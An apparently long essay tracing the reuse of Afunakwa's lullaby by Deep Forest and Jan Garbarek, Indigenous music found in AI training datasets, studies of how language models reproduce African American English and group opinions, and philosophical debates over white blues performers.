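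Everyone in that correspondence was arguing about whether Zemp, UNESCO or a record distributor had consented, and none of the letters went to Malaita. Afunakwa could hardly have expected her song to be used to sell shampoo when she sang it for a visiting researcher.

The Norwegian saxophonist Jan Garbarek learned the tune from Deep Forest. The album gave no source for it, and he wrongly assumed that it came from Central Africa, as much of the other material did. In 1996 he recorded it on soprano saxophone with harmonies like those of a Protestant hymn. He called it "Pygmy Lullaby", and the notes described it as a traditional African melody that he had arranged. Garbarek was already one of Europe's most admired jazz musicians, and nobody could accuse the performance of mocking anyone. Feld calls it prayer-like, though he does not much like it. The care in the playing gives listeners less reason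 to suspect that the title is wrong.

Two years later the journalist Marit Lie of NRK, Norway's public broadcaster, told Garbarek where the song came from. He was surprised and somewhat dismayed, and promised to give the right title if he played it in concert. He added that folk music inspired him, as it had Grieg, but was not a scholarly concern. NRK then ran a critical item in which the presenter wrongly attributed the lullaby again, this time to Samoa. The presenter also said that Deep Forest and Garbarek had earned millions from the song while Afunakwa and Zemp had received nothing.

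Garbarek telephoned Feld to say that he had paid. TONO, the agency that collects royalties in Norway, divides the income from songs of oral tradition between the performer and a fund for folk music. It had judged half of "Pygmy Lullaby" to be Garbarek's own work and withheld the other half of the royalties. Garbarek considered the withheld half compensation for using the melody, whether or not the money ever reached the people who made the music.

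This answer is stronger than it first appears, because Garbarek had followed the rules exactly. The Norwegian Press Council took his side in 1999, although a broadcasting board had earlier defended the programme while calling its claim about millions inaccurate. But paying a folk-music fund compensates folk music in general, and a fund could hardly have sent money to Malaita when the music was credited to Africa. Garbarek also argued that he was not responsible for Deep Forest's mistake and would correct the title once someone proved it wrong. That was reasonable in 1996, but less so by November 1998, after Feld had mailed him the articles.

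### Faults that come apart

Feld attributes all this mainly to power, because record companies had contracts and lawyers and the singers had neither. This explains well who kept the money, but it is less helpful for deciding what each person did wrong, since different people were responsible for different faults in these records, and fixing one fault would have left the others in place.

Madonna's label paid and gave credit, but the Ba-Benzélé still received neither money nor mention, because their credit had been missing since 1973. If Deep Forest had flown to Malaita, obtained Afunakwa's consent and paid her well, their talk of little men and women would still have been primitivist, presenting living people as a relic of everyone else's past, and it would still have put her on the wrong continent. Garbarek dropped the jungle imagery but still placed the song on the wrong continent. His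 error is the easiest to forgive and was perhaps the easiest to prevent, since a letter to Zemp would have been enough. Only consent is missing from every case. Feld records nobody, at any stage, asking either woman whether strangers could reuse what she had sung, and in 2000 nobody knew whether Afunakwa or her community had heard "Sweet Lullaby" or "Pygmy Lullaby".

Credit and income are linked more closely than the others, because people who are named tend to be the ones who get paid. Le Chant du Monde, which published Zemp's series for the Musée de l'Homme, discovered another unlicensed sample on Deep Forest's album and won an out-of-court settlement from the producers. It could do so because it was a company with a catalogue and a claim it could document. "Rorogwela" counted as oral tradition, and Feld observes how easily the meaning of that phrase shifts from "a community shares this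 song" to "this song belongs to no one in particular".

Defenders of musical mixing can fairly answer some of these criticisms by pointing out that musicians have always learned from whatever they could hear, that audiences enjoy the results, and that without Deep Forest almost nobody would have heard Afunakwa. Feld agrees that audiences enjoy the music. But most people who bought the album did not know they were hearing Afunakwa, and Garbarek, who listened more closely than most, was mistaken about where the song came from.

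Skilled musicians can also pass on subtler errors. In the 1890s the American pianist John Comfort Fillmore transcribed Native American songs from wax cylinders and added piano harmonies. He believed that the melodies followed universal laws of acoustics, and that his chords were what the singers had meant but could not realise. Franz Boas, the leading anthropologist of the day, accepted this at first and later rejected it. Feld places Garbarek's arrangement in the same tradition, which seems a little unfair, since Garbarek never claimed to know what the Baegu meant. But both musicians filled the gaps in an unfamiliar song with habits from their own training, and the results sounded more finished to Western ears than the originals did. A language model with few examples of a group's speech can similarly fill the gaps with patterns it has learned from everyone else.

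### From samples to training data

A sample is a piece of somebody's recording, so anyone who knows the original can identify it. Zemp recognised Afunakwa as soon as he played the album. The beer bottle was only an imitation, but it stayed close enough to one performance for Feld to name the side and track. A generative model blends so many recordings that if a user asks for a Melanesian lullaby, the voice on the resulting track usually won't belong to any real singer, and later scholars will have no single recording to trace it to.

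There are exceptions. The Atlantic's *The Millions of Songs Mashed Into AI-Generated Music*, by Alex Reisner, opens with two ice dancers who competed to an AI-generated song containing recognisable lines from a 1998 hit by the New Radicals. Record companies suing Suno, a popular music generator, have submitted dozens of tracks that closely resemble famous recordings, including Michael Jackson's "Thriller". People catch these copies because millions know the originals and large companies pay others to listen. A copied Baegu lullaby would go unnoticed unless a Baegu listener or Hugo Zemp heard it.

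Feld noticed that none of the musicians who reworked "Rorogwela" needed to know Afunakwa's name, the song's title or where it came from. The people who sampled her treated her voice as a sound, which Garbarek then treated as a melody. A developer can train a model on a song without even having heard it. WBUR (2026) reported that Suno and its rival Udio let users with no musical skill or practice produce a tune inspired by almost any of the world's musical traditions.

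Mistaken labels can also get into a model. Several of the collections that developers share consist of links to online tracks, and the largest also supplies metadata, the descriptive details for each track. If such a collection included "Pygmy Lullaby" under its printed title, a model that learns to connect titles with sounds would have one example suggesting that Central African lullabies sound like a Baegu song with Lutheran chords. One track among twelve million would make almost no difference, but a handful of bad labels could noticeably distort a model's version of a tradition with only a few dozen recordings online. In 1998 Marit Lie could telephone Garbarek about his mistaken label, but music generated by a model has no sleeve on which a listener could spot the error.

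Music collected for one purpose is again being used for another. Zemp recorded for an archive and UNESCO published for education, but Deep Forest later described its "native melodies" as raw material. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Four music datasets holding millions of tracks are being shared*, academics published the Free Music Archive dataset in 2017 for research on how software searches and sorts music. The artists in it had agreed to free sharing before anyone could have told them about music generators. The phrase "freely available" now has much the same effect as "oral tradition" had for record companies, because it describes how people get the music but suggests that nobody in particular has a say over it.

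The comparison does not hold for the individual singer. Deep Forest built a hit on the voice of one woman, Afunakwa, whereas a model probably takes very little from any one recording, and the model's owner could remove that recording without noticing a difference. The model learns something closer to the manner of the whole group. Payment and a corrected credit could have partly addressed Afunakwa's personal grievance. It is much less clear who should be paid when a model copies the way Baegu women sing to children.

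### Māori and Aboriginal music in the datasets

In June 2026 The Atlantic published a tool for searching four large music datasets that circulate among AI developers. One lists 12 million tracks, another lists 9 million, and the other two have more than 100,000 each. Developers have downloaded them thousands of times. Reisner showed that Google had trained models on the Free Music Archive collection and that Stability AI had used some songs from it, but he could not establish who had used the other three datasets.

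Musicians in Australia and New Zealand used a search tool to look for their own work and found a great deal of it. APRA AMCOS's *Songs from Midnight Oil, Crowded House, Sia, Lorde, Stan Walker & more* (2026), a statement from the society that collects royalties for songwriters in both countries, says the tool shows which tracks developers have fed into AI systems. It lists Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander artists including Yothu Yindi, Gurrumul, William Barton and Christine Anu, and Māori artists including Maisey Rika, Marlon Williams and Horomona Horo, and describes their songs as stolen.

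The tool does not show that anyone trained a model on the songs. Jenke (2026), in *Thousands Of Australian Artists' Songs Stolen In AI Data Heist*, notes in passing that a song can appear in a dataset without being used for training, although the headline calls the songs stolen. Husband (2026), in *Dame Hinewehi Mohi*, later introduced the story for a Māori radio station as a revelation that AI companies had used the songs. The claim grew firmer as it passed between outlets, much as the island credited with the lullaby changed. APRA AMCOS also has an interest in the story, since it sells licences and was lobbying against a copyright exemption for AI companies that same week.

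Other evidence makes the suspicion reasonable. The Atlantic reports that Google trained a model on 44 million tracks in 2022, and that Suno described its training music in a 2024 court filing as essentially everything of reasonable quality on the open internet. In July 2026 Mixmag's *AI music generator Suno scraped “millions of songs” from YouTube and Deezer* reported that a data leak showed Suno had trained on more than two million clips. It would be surprising if companies collecting on that scale had missed Yothu Yindi. But this is an inference from scale, weaker than the proof Zemp had when he heard Afunakwa's voice come out of his loudspeakers. Companies could settle the question by publishing lists of their training music. When Reisner asked Suno, a spokesperson described its safeguards and did not acknowledge any particular track, whereas Hancock did give an answer in 1985, though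 it may have been debatable.

The complaints go beyond payment. Dame Hinewehi Mohi, who directs Māori membership at APRA AMCOS, said that scraping leaves music "distilled, diluted, and disconnected from its origins", which is close to a definition of schizophonia from someone affected by it. Leah Flanagan, who runs the society's Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander programmes, said that many of the recordings contain cultural knowledge, and that both copyright and community protocols govern them. She added that some of the material had never been available for commercial use on any terms, though she did not identify these recordings in the statement. If she is right, the offence in those cases would be more like Díaz playing consecrated rhythms in a concert hall than a failure to pay.

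These are mostly well-known artists who release music under their own names, so they are better placed than Afunakwa was to search a database, find themselves and object in public. The tool searches by artist, so it is much less useful to the relatives of a singer whom a researcher recorded decades ago and listed only as "young woman".

Hill (2026) reports in *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI’s grab for Indigenous knowledge* that Amber Craig, a Māori technologist, treats information of any kind as a living *taonga*, or treasure, which has *whakapapa*, or genealogy, and which people look after but do not own. On that view, the line of descent from singer to recording to copy is part of the recording, and a company that discards this lineage damages what it took even if it pays for every track.

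Recordings of speech raise the same problem more sharply, because they carry the speaker's voice as well as the words. Lin, Tsai and colleagues (2026) explain in *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* that an engineer can delete a name from a text or crop a face out of a photograph, but a speech signal carries the words, accent, emotion and speaker's identity together. A developer who trains a system on recordings of an elder's stories therefore uses the elder's voice as well as her language. Voice generators can then separate the voice from the person, and the survey lists professional voice actors among those who have already lost work to synthetic copies.

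Making the elder's synthetic voice more accurate would not settle whether she or her community wanted it. A community might welcome a synthetic voice for its schools and still want to choose whose voice the children hear.

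## How accurately do today's models reproduce a group's speech and views?

Models recognise a group's speech better than they produce it, and they reproduce the group's average opinion better than the disagreements among its members. Much of the evidence comes from models released between 2023 and early 2025, which are old for this field, so the results may not hold for current models.

### Grammar

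Many of the dialect tests use African American Language, which linguists also call African American English or African American Vernacular English. Its grammar has rules that mainstream English lacks. One is habitual *be*, as in "he be working", which means that he works regularly. Another is negative concord, which uses several negative words to express a single negation, as in "I don't never have no problems".

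Dunlap and McCoy (2026), in *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, compared how often models and native speakers use seven such features. Their human material came from 272 transcribed interviews in the Corpus of Regional African American Language, with speakers born between 1890 and 2005, and from about 110,000 tweets. They then asked three models from 2024 to play an African American man or woman from a particular city who is telling an interviewer their life story, and collected 1,000 such interviews from each model. A program counted the features in both sets. These are the rates per 10,000 sentences for four of them:

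| Feature | Example | Human speakers | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3 8B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Ain't* | "I ain't doing all that" | 85 | 254 | 159 | 0.7 |
| Negative concord | "I don't never have no problems" | 515 | 188 | 231 | 23 |
| Habitual *be* | "He be doing too much" | 30 | 5 | 14 | 11 |
| Perfective *done* | "I done lost my wallet" | 11 | 4 | 2 | 0.1 |

Gemma used *ain't* three times as often as the speakers did, but habitual *be* only a sixth as often. A person imitating the dialect badly might make the same mistake, because *ain't* is widely known and many other English speakers use it, while habitual *be* takes some learning. GPT-4o-mini hardly used *ain't* in its interviews. When Dunlap and McCoy asked for tweets instead, it used the word 116 times per 10,000 sentences, compared with 242 for human tweeters and 881 for Llama. GPT-4o-mini's tweets also used habitual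 *be* twice as often as the human ones. The same model can therefore underuse a dialect's features in one kind of text and overuse them in another.

The models also use the features in different places than the speakers do. In African American Language, speakers can leave out a form of *to be*, as in "your mama a weight-lifter". In its interviews, GPT-4o-mini left the verb out after "it" about three times as often as the speakers did. By the program's count, none of the models left it out after "he", "she" or "they", where the speakers often did.

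These counts are less exact than they appear. Dunlap and McCoy report that their detectors were at least 96 per cent accurate on a sample of about 500 hand-labelled sentences. But only about 3.5 per cent of the speakers' sentences had missing verbs, so a program that found none of them would also have scored about 96 per cent. A difference as large as 515 against 23 would probably remain even if the detectors made many errors, but some of the smaller differences might not.

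Dunlap and McCoy also read thirty of the generated interviews. The interviews repeatedly featured absent fathers, drug dealers on the corner, and narrators who escaped the neighbourhood through basketball or the army, along with pride in Black history and mentoring of younger people. The tone was often too cheerful. On a scale from -1 to 1, GPT-4o-mini's sentences averaged 0.26 for positive feeling, against 0.135 for the real ones. The stories read like melodrama, with hardship bravely overcome. Dunlap and McCoy did not report how often the real speakers mentioned poverty or violence, so their reading shows that the stories were alike but not how much they exaggerated.

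Those models were told to sound African American. De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, tested what models do when nobody mentions dialect. They took 100 five-turn excerpts from the same collection of interviews and had models write the sixth turn from a one-line summary of what the speaker says next. They used GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both from April 2025, and ran Gemini with and without "reasoning", the working-out that some models write before they answer. At least one of five dialect features appeared in 14 per cent of the real turns, compared with 7.5 per cent of GPT-4.1 mini's turns, 7.1 per cent of Gemini's without reasoning and 5.0 per cent with it. The human figure is less certain because it comes from only 100 turns, while each model figure comes from 5,000. Another 100 real turns could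 easily have given 9 or 20 per cent.

Gemini with reasoning used the dialect less than the other versions did, but was by far the best at recognising it. When De Timmerman and colleagues asked whether a given feature occurred in an excerpt, it scored up to 0.91 against a linguist's labels, where 1 is perfect. Without reasoning, Gemini scored at most 0.69. Jaap Kunst's knowledge of gamelan was similarly stronger in recognition than in use.

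Models seem to have learned more African American English than they normally use. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six openly available models. After the opening "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of them preferred the continuation "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room". All six leaned towards standard English across a larger set of real tweets, and negative concord (as in "ain't doing no dishes") triggered the preference most strongly. The researchers then recorded how each model's internal activity differed between dialect and standard versions of the same sentences, and added that difference while the model was running. This moved the models about twice as far towards matching the writer's dialect as the next best method, without retraining.

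If a slight intervention is enough to make models write in African American Language, they could already produce the dialect but tended not to. This fits the finding in *Rejected Dialects* that reward models give it lower scores. That doesn't mean models should use it more, since some Black users find a chatbot's attempts at their speech alienating.

### What people consider important

A model with perfect grammar could still talk about the wrong things. *Cultural Authenticity* (MacMurray van Liemt, Davani and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google, tests models for "authenticity", defined as a match with local priorities. The researchers asked people in nine countries to say, in their own words, which "artifacts, practices or other attributes" mattered most in their culture, and sorted the answers into eleven categories, such as cuisine, customs and architecture. They then put 85 kinds of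 request about each country's culture to Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, models from 2024 and 2025, five times each, and counted which categories came up in the replies.

On average, 45 per cent of people's mentions fell under architecture and physical spaces, 14 per cent under customs and half a per cent under sport. The models weighted the categories much more evenly. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku matched local priorities less well the more a country differed culturally from the United States, though Gemini showed no such trend. The three models' errors were almost identical, with correlations of about 0.97. MacMurray van Liemt and colleagues infer a shared bias in the training data, and suggest that the models portray cultures as a tourist would see them and miss what residents care about beneath the surface.

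The data don't fully support that conclusion. The researchers counted a category whenever it appeared anywhere in a reply, so a reply that mentions all eleven categories gives each about 9 per cent, even if most of the reply is about one of them. Three models that all write thorough replies will therefore have similar profiles and similar errors, even if they have nothing else in common. The residents' answers were not especially deep either. Values and beliefs made up less than 7 per cent of their mentions, and one French respondent answered with the baguette, the beret and snails. The question put "artifacts" first, which may explain the low share.

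When asked what matters to them, people name two or three things, but a model gives an encyclopedic answer. This is a problem when the model speaks as a member of a group, because a persona that mentions food, festivals, fashion and architecture all at once doesn't sound like a particular person.

Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, tested whether models that write a language well also reproduce its speakers' views, using Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese. They asked models to imagine surveying ten random people on a topic, without naming a country, and compared the share in favour with results from the World Values Survey, a long-running study of beliefs across the world, and its European counterpart. The models were three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and three OpenAI models released between 2022 and 2024.

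Gemma models that were more skilled in a language matched its speakers' opinions better in all four languages. For the OpenAI models this was clearly true only in English, and in Dutch the more skilled models matched worse. Five of the six models were closer to American opinion than to Dutch opinion when they answered in Dutch, whereas none leaned towards American opinion in Portuguese. The best scores were only about 0.4, where 1 would mean that the model ranked the topics by popularity exactly as the population did. With three models in each family, one unusual model can change the trend, so the Dutch result may not mean much. But it is enough to show that models with greater skill in a language do not reliably match its speakers' opinions better.

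### Music

Like Fillmore with his piano chords, music generators tend to default to the styles they have learned best. *Bias beyond Borders* (Solak, Grötschla and colleagues, 2025) tested four commercial systems, Suno, Udio, Mureka and Riffusion, in versions available in the spring and summer of 2025. The researchers wrote style descriptions based on about 9,300 artists from 79 countries, gave them to the systems with synthetic lyrics, and compared the roughly 73,000 resulting tracks with 93,000 real ones. Software converted each track into numbers describing its sound, and the researchers measured how far the generated tracks as a group lay from the real ones.

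All four systems did considerably worse on music from Africa and from southern and western Asia than on North American music. On one measure, the distance for sub-Saharan African music was 1.7 to 3 times that for North American music, depending on the system. Solak and colleagues also examined the six regional genres with the poorest scores. In five of them, Mureka's versions were closer to real pop and rock than to real examples of the genre. Suno's ghazals, a form of sung love poetry from South Asia and Iran, were closer to pop than to other ghazals.

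A country's wealth does not fully explain the pattern. Australian pub rock also did poorly, while K-pop and southern hip hop, which have large audiences and a lot of audio online, did nearly as well as mainstream styles. This suggests that the supply of recordings also matters. *Missing Melodies* (2024) found that about 86 per cent of the hours of music in the datasets available to researchers came from the Global North.

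More recordings might not be enough, because some of the tools have Western assumptions built in. *Who Gets Heard?* (Mehta, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of MIDI, a common format that stores music as a list of notes. MIDI is designed for Western pitches and regular beats, so it handles badly any music whose tuning falls between a piano's keys, as a gamelan's does. Datasets may also divide house music into tiny subgenres but label much of the world's music simply "world". The paper draws on interviews with musicians and researchers and reports no measurements, but its account would explain why a generator produces a *raga*, an Indian melodic framework, that a trained listener finds distorted.

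The distances in *Bias beyond Borders* may be inaccurate because the software that compares the tracks learned from existing recordings too, and it may be unreliable for music that was rare in them. Human listeners agreed that some generated tracks had drifted towards the mainstream, but the researchers had picked those tracks as examples of the problem.

### The missing 40 per cent

Suppose 60 per cent of a group would answer yes to a question and 40 per cent would answer no, and a model speaking as a member of the group answers yes every time. Each answer is typical of the group, so nobody who saw only one could reasonably object to it. But anyone who collected a hundred would wrongly conclude that the group was unanimous.

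Statisticians can put a number on the loss with the total variation distance, which adds up the differences between two sets of proportions and halves the result. It runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap at all. Here it is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(|1-0.6| + |0-0.4|\big) = 0.4$$

A common way of scoring models rewards them for always giving the majority's answer. The test picks a member of the group at random and checks whether the model gives the same answer. If 60 per cent of the group says yes, a model that always says yes will agree with that person 60 per cent of the time. A more faithful model, which says yes in 60 per cent of its answers and no in the rest, will agree only $0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 52$ per cent of the time. Training for a high score on this test therefore teaches a model to leave out the minority's answer.

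Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, fine-tuned six small open models on individual people's answers to the World Values Survey, then asked them to answer as particular people from 14 countries, specified by age, sex, class and other traits. The tuned models agreed with the real respondents more often, by 1.7 to 11.9 points out of 100, but their answers became much more alike. On a measure of how far answers differ between people from different countries, real respondents scored 37.9. The models scored between 17.5 and 31.2 before tuning and below 11 afterwards. When asked how often they attend religious services, the tuned models gave answers that clustered on the most popular of seven options, which only 39 per cent of people had chosen.

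Survey questions come with fixed options, and people's answers vary more when they use their own words. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, collected free answers from 3,200 people in the United States, covering 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. Some participants answered as themselves, while others answered as they imagined a member of a different group would. The researchers then asked four models, including the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to answer each question a hundred times from the perspective of each identity.

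The models' answers were less varied than people's for nearly every group and on nearly every measure. When the researchers placed the answers on a five-point scale, a hundred answers from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 tended to cover only three of the points. When answering as non-binary people, the models often wrote complaints about others ignoring their pronouns, but their answers didn't reflect that pronouns vary among non-binary people. One real participant used both "he" and "they" and called the matter "a bit complicated". Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, did not help much. GPT-4 began writing nonsense before its answers became as varied as people's.

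Wang and colleagues also found "misportrayal", where a model sounds more like outsiders imitating a group than like the group itself. They tested four models with six measures of similarity, making 24 comparisons for each identity. When asked what life in America is like for a person with a given identity, the models sounded more like outsiders in 18 of the 24 comparisons for people with impaired vision, 16 for non-binary people and 23 for White people. When GPT-4 played a person with impaired vision and was asked about immigration, it mentioned not being able to see pictures of crowds at the border, a detail a sighted person might well think of first. The effect did not appear when the task was to judge whether a message was offensive, so misportrayal depends on the question as well as the group.

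The likely cause is that online text seldom records who wrote it. When a passage names a group, its author may well be an outsider, and White people in particular rarely mention that they are White. Using names in prompts partly avoids this problem. GPT-4 usually sounded more like real Black men and women when the prompt used a name such as Darnell Pierre instead of "a Black man", presumably because names appear more often next to people's own words.

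Wang and colleagues expect both faults to persist in newer models as long as developers train them in the same way. This is persuasive for misportrayal, since more text of the same kind won't show who wrote it. Their explanation of flattening is weaker. They argue that the usual training formula rewards likely answers and so suppresses the others, but in the 60/40 case that formula penalises a model least when it gives "yes" a probability of exactly 60 per cent. The minority answer is more likely to disappear later, when developers reward one preferred kind of reply or set the model to choose its likeliest answer. Zhang and colleagues suspect that another cause is the tendency of neural networks to settle on overly simple solutions. None of these causes looks impossible to fix, but a bigger model would not necessarily fix them.

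### Doubts about the measurements

Many of these results come from giving models a questionnaire designed for people. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) examined three assumptions behind such tests: that a model's score doesn't depend on how the test is laid out, that a match with a culture on some issues predicts a match on others, and that prompts can reliably steer a model towards a culture's perspective. All three failed for the leading models they tried. Small changes in method could change the result a great deal, and reporting only some of the experiments could make a model look better or worse than it was.

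Rystrøm and colleagues also found that models changed their answers when a question was reworded, and these changes were far larger than the differences between samples of one country's population. A model's consistency was a better predictor of how closely it matched public opinion than its language skill was.

The instability depends partly on how researchers ask the question. Some now ask the model for percentages across a whole population instead of repeatedly asking it to answer as one person. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) cites a study of this method in which rewording the prompt made little difference, with correlations above 0.96 between the two versions.

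Accuracy also depends on whether the model is asked to answer as a member of the group or to predict what a member would say. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) put 101 survey questions to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, and compared the answers with those of people in 13 countries. When the prompt mentioned no country, GPT-5.4's answers differed from the real populations' answers by 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1. Telling it to answer as a person from the country reduced this to 0.31, and asking it to *predict* what such a person would say reduced it to 0.27. Prediction also worked better for Gemini and Qwen, but made no difference for Claude. Asking a model to predict what Egyptians would say is therefore probably a better way to learn what they think than asking it to answer as an Egyptian.

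The remaining distance looks worse than it is, because Wedgwood and colleagues compared a single answer from the model with the spread of answers in a whole population. On a question that splits people 60/40, even the best single answer is 0.4 away, so no model could have scored zero.

Nearly all of this research uses countries to stand for cultures, so a perfect score for Indonesia would not show whether a model could tell Javanese culture from Sundanese. In *Hire Your Anthropologist!*, AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) reviewed 20 widely used tests of cultural competence and found six recurring faults, including this one, treating one annotator as the voice of a whole culture, and assuming agreement where people disagree. Some researchers have begun to look below the national level. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) uses a survey of 29 European countries and Israel to compare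 how nationality and other social factors affect how well models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, match people's values.

### Have newer models closed the gaps?

Newer models match national averages more closely, at least on familiar questions. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises an earlier test of five GPT models, which all gave answers similar to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. In the later versions, naming a country in the prompt improved the match for 71 to 81 per cent of countries, but a Western default remained.

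Daryani and colleagues tested four models from 2026: GPT-5.5, Qwen3.6-Plus, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. They asked the models to estimate, in percentages, how people in each of 40 countries would answer ten questions on topics such as religion, obedience and national pride. Researchers commonly use these questions to place countries on a map of the world's values. The models' estimates generally put each country close to its position in the most recent survey. Because the map is well known, the models may partly have been recalling published results, but that is reasonable if a model only has to describe a country.

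The models were much worse at tracking change. Their picture of a country tended to lag several years behind the latest survey, whose fieldwork ended around 2023. When Daryani and colleagues asked about earlier years, the models captured only part of the change, produced nonexistent shifts in countries that had changed little, and rarely reflected a country's return towards its older values. Like the foreign music teachers Trimillos described, they reproduce an older version of the culture, which may still match the views of an older generation.

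There is much less evidence on speech and on variety within groups. None of these studies includes GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4, the newest generation at the end of 2026. The most recent dialect study tested small models from April 2025, and the version with reasoning recognised African American Language better but used it less. More capable models may therefore not reproduce a group's voice more faithfully unless developers aim for that.

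Wang and colleagues compared the answers models gave when speaking as members of a group with what members say about themselves and what outsiders imagine members would say. This is the most informative comparison for judging how a model speaks as a member, but they used models from 2023. They paid their participants 12 dollars an hour, so a company that sells a current model could easily afford to repeat the comparison.

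## When does fluent imitation become misrepresentation?

People who hear a convincing voice draw conclusions about the speaker that can be wrong even when the grammar is right. Philosophers have argued about this mostly in connection with the blues, which began as African American folk music and later attracted many white performers. Almost none of them doubt that white musicians can make the right sounds, but they disagree about what else a listener is entitled to expect.

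### Can white people sing the blues?

In 1968 the jazz critic Ralph Gleason wrote that the blues was Black people's music, that whites diminished it at best and stole it at worst, and that they had no moral right to use it. Rudinow (1994), in *Race, Ethnicity, Expressive Authenticity*, took up Gleason's question, "Can White People Sing the Blues?" Rudinow's students tended to answer by naming the white guitarist Stevie Ray Vaughan, but he thought this didn't settle the question because Gleason's complaint was about credentials.

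Rudinow calls the missing credential authenticity, a type of credibility that comes from "having the appropriate relationship to an original source". The appropriate relationship depends on the kind of thing. A painting is an authentic Rembrandt only if Rembrandt painted it, whereas a Cajun recipe can be more or less authentic, depending on how closely it follows a source within the culture. Blues is more like the recipe. A typical blues song has a simple chord progression shared with many other songs, no fixed key or instruments, and words the singer can change on the spot. The singer has little score to be faithful to, so authenticity has to lie in the style and in what the singer expresses through it.

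Rudinow found the strongest case against white blues in the work of the poet and critic Amiri Baraka. One of the two arguments he identified there, the proprietary argument, holds that the blues belongs to African Americans and that white performers take it from them. Baraka described a pattern in which the American mainstream dismissed each Black innovation as inferior, then admired it, then sold white imitations without credit. The obvious reply is that music legally belongs to individuals, who can sell it, and that by the 1990s a company called King of Spades Music owned all of Robert Johnson's songs.

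According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Aesthetics of Popular Music*, Rudinow denies that a community can own a style. His 1994 paper is more sympathetic to Baraka than this suggests. He wrote that the legal objection does very little damage, because the community's claim rests on having developed the blues as a way of communicating among themselves, which copyright was never designed to cover. In any case, ownership and misrepresentation are separate matters, because someone can take what belongs to others and be completely honest about what they took.

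The experiential access argument holds that nobody can understand the blues, or sincerely express anything in it, without having lived as a Black person in America. Charlie Parker put the idea simply: "If you don't live it, it won't come out of your horn." To Baraka, a white blues singer seemed "an even more violent contradiction of terms" than a middle-class one.

Rudinow first answers that the argument excludes too many people. Most Black Americans of his day knew slavery, sharecropping and the Mississippi Delta of the 1920s only at second hand, just as white Americans did. By the same reasoning, young Black singers would be inauthentic too, unless people inherit their ancestors' memories. But this answer is a little hasty, because the relevant experience need not be sharecropping. Winsby points out in *Lady Sings the Blues* that discrimination and violence have remained part of many African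 Americans' lives long after slavery, and a singer born in 1960 could know them at first hand.

Rudinow then considers a better version of the argument, in which the blues is a kind of code. Dirty Red sang about a card game between a monkey and a baboon in which the monkey grabs the money and runs. Listeners who knew that the monkey stood for a Black man and the baboon for a white man heard a more dangerous song than other people. When Muddy Waters sang about a black cat bone and a mojo, he was naming charms from a religion that enslaved people had brought from West Africa. Someone who doesn't know these references misses much of what the songs mean.

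But outsiders can learn a code if insiders are willing to teach it. Rudinow gives the examples of Johnny Otis, a bandleader of Greek descent who spent forty years in rhythm and blues, and Dr. John, the only white member of a Black artists' cooperative. He concludes that authenticity depends on performers' mastery of the idiom and their integrity in using it. He judges integrity by signs, in or around the performance, that they recognise and acknowledge their debts. Baraka had allowed for something similar when he wrote that the best white jazz musicians had learned the attitude behind the music.

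The philosopher Paul C. Taylor replied in 1995 with a new version of the experiential argument. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Taylor held that an authentic performance must bear witness to what he called "racialized moral pain". On this view, a performance passes if it produces the right feeling in informed listeners, and white performers tend to fail because those listeners care who is singing. Rudinow objected in *Reply to Taylor* (1995) that nobody could apply such a test to most other music, and that Taylor had assumed the blues to be a single, unchanging project. He added that many Black musicians and listeners admire the best white players, who therefore seem to pass Taylor's own test.

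That last point is weaker than it seems, because a Black listener can love Vaughan's playing without hearing it as testimony about racism. Taylor's idea of bearing witness is stronger than his test. A witness has to have been there, and skill can't substitute for that. A singer doesn't need that experience when everyone takes the song as just a song, but the singer's life matters if the audience takes it as testimony.

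Winsby accepts, for the sake of argument, that a blues singer must have suffered in the relevant way. She argues that women of any race can sing the blues authentically because they share the experience of oppression, especially of having others ignore what they say. She quotes the comedian George Carlin's warning that knowing which notes to play is not enough, because "you need to know why they need to be played". Sexism may not give a white woman the right sort of knowledge for a song about racism, but even Winsby's broader account requires the singer to have lived a certain kind of life.

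Musicians have not settled the matter either. *Black and White and the Blues* (Bernstein, 2021) introduces the work of Adam Gussow, a white harmonica player and scholar who learned from two Black musicians. Gussow contrasts "black bluesism", the view that the blues is a Black thing, with "blues universalism", and refuses to commit to either. He illustrates universalism with a slogan from Mississippi's visitor centres, "No black. No white. Just the blues." He likes its friendliness but notes that most of Mississippi's greatest blues performers were Black, and that tourists come because of them. The slogan could mislead someone about the music's history even if nobody performs the music.

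### Could a model take the outsider's route?

A language model can meet part of what Rudinow asks of outsiders. Current evidence shows models still misuse the dialects they imitate, but developers could probably correct much of that. The secret code is also less of an obstacle than one might expect, because a model trained on books about the blues can explain a mojo or a black cat bone, perhaps better than many fans can. However, it has learned only the part of the code that someone explained in print, and singers originally used the code to keep some listeners from understanding.

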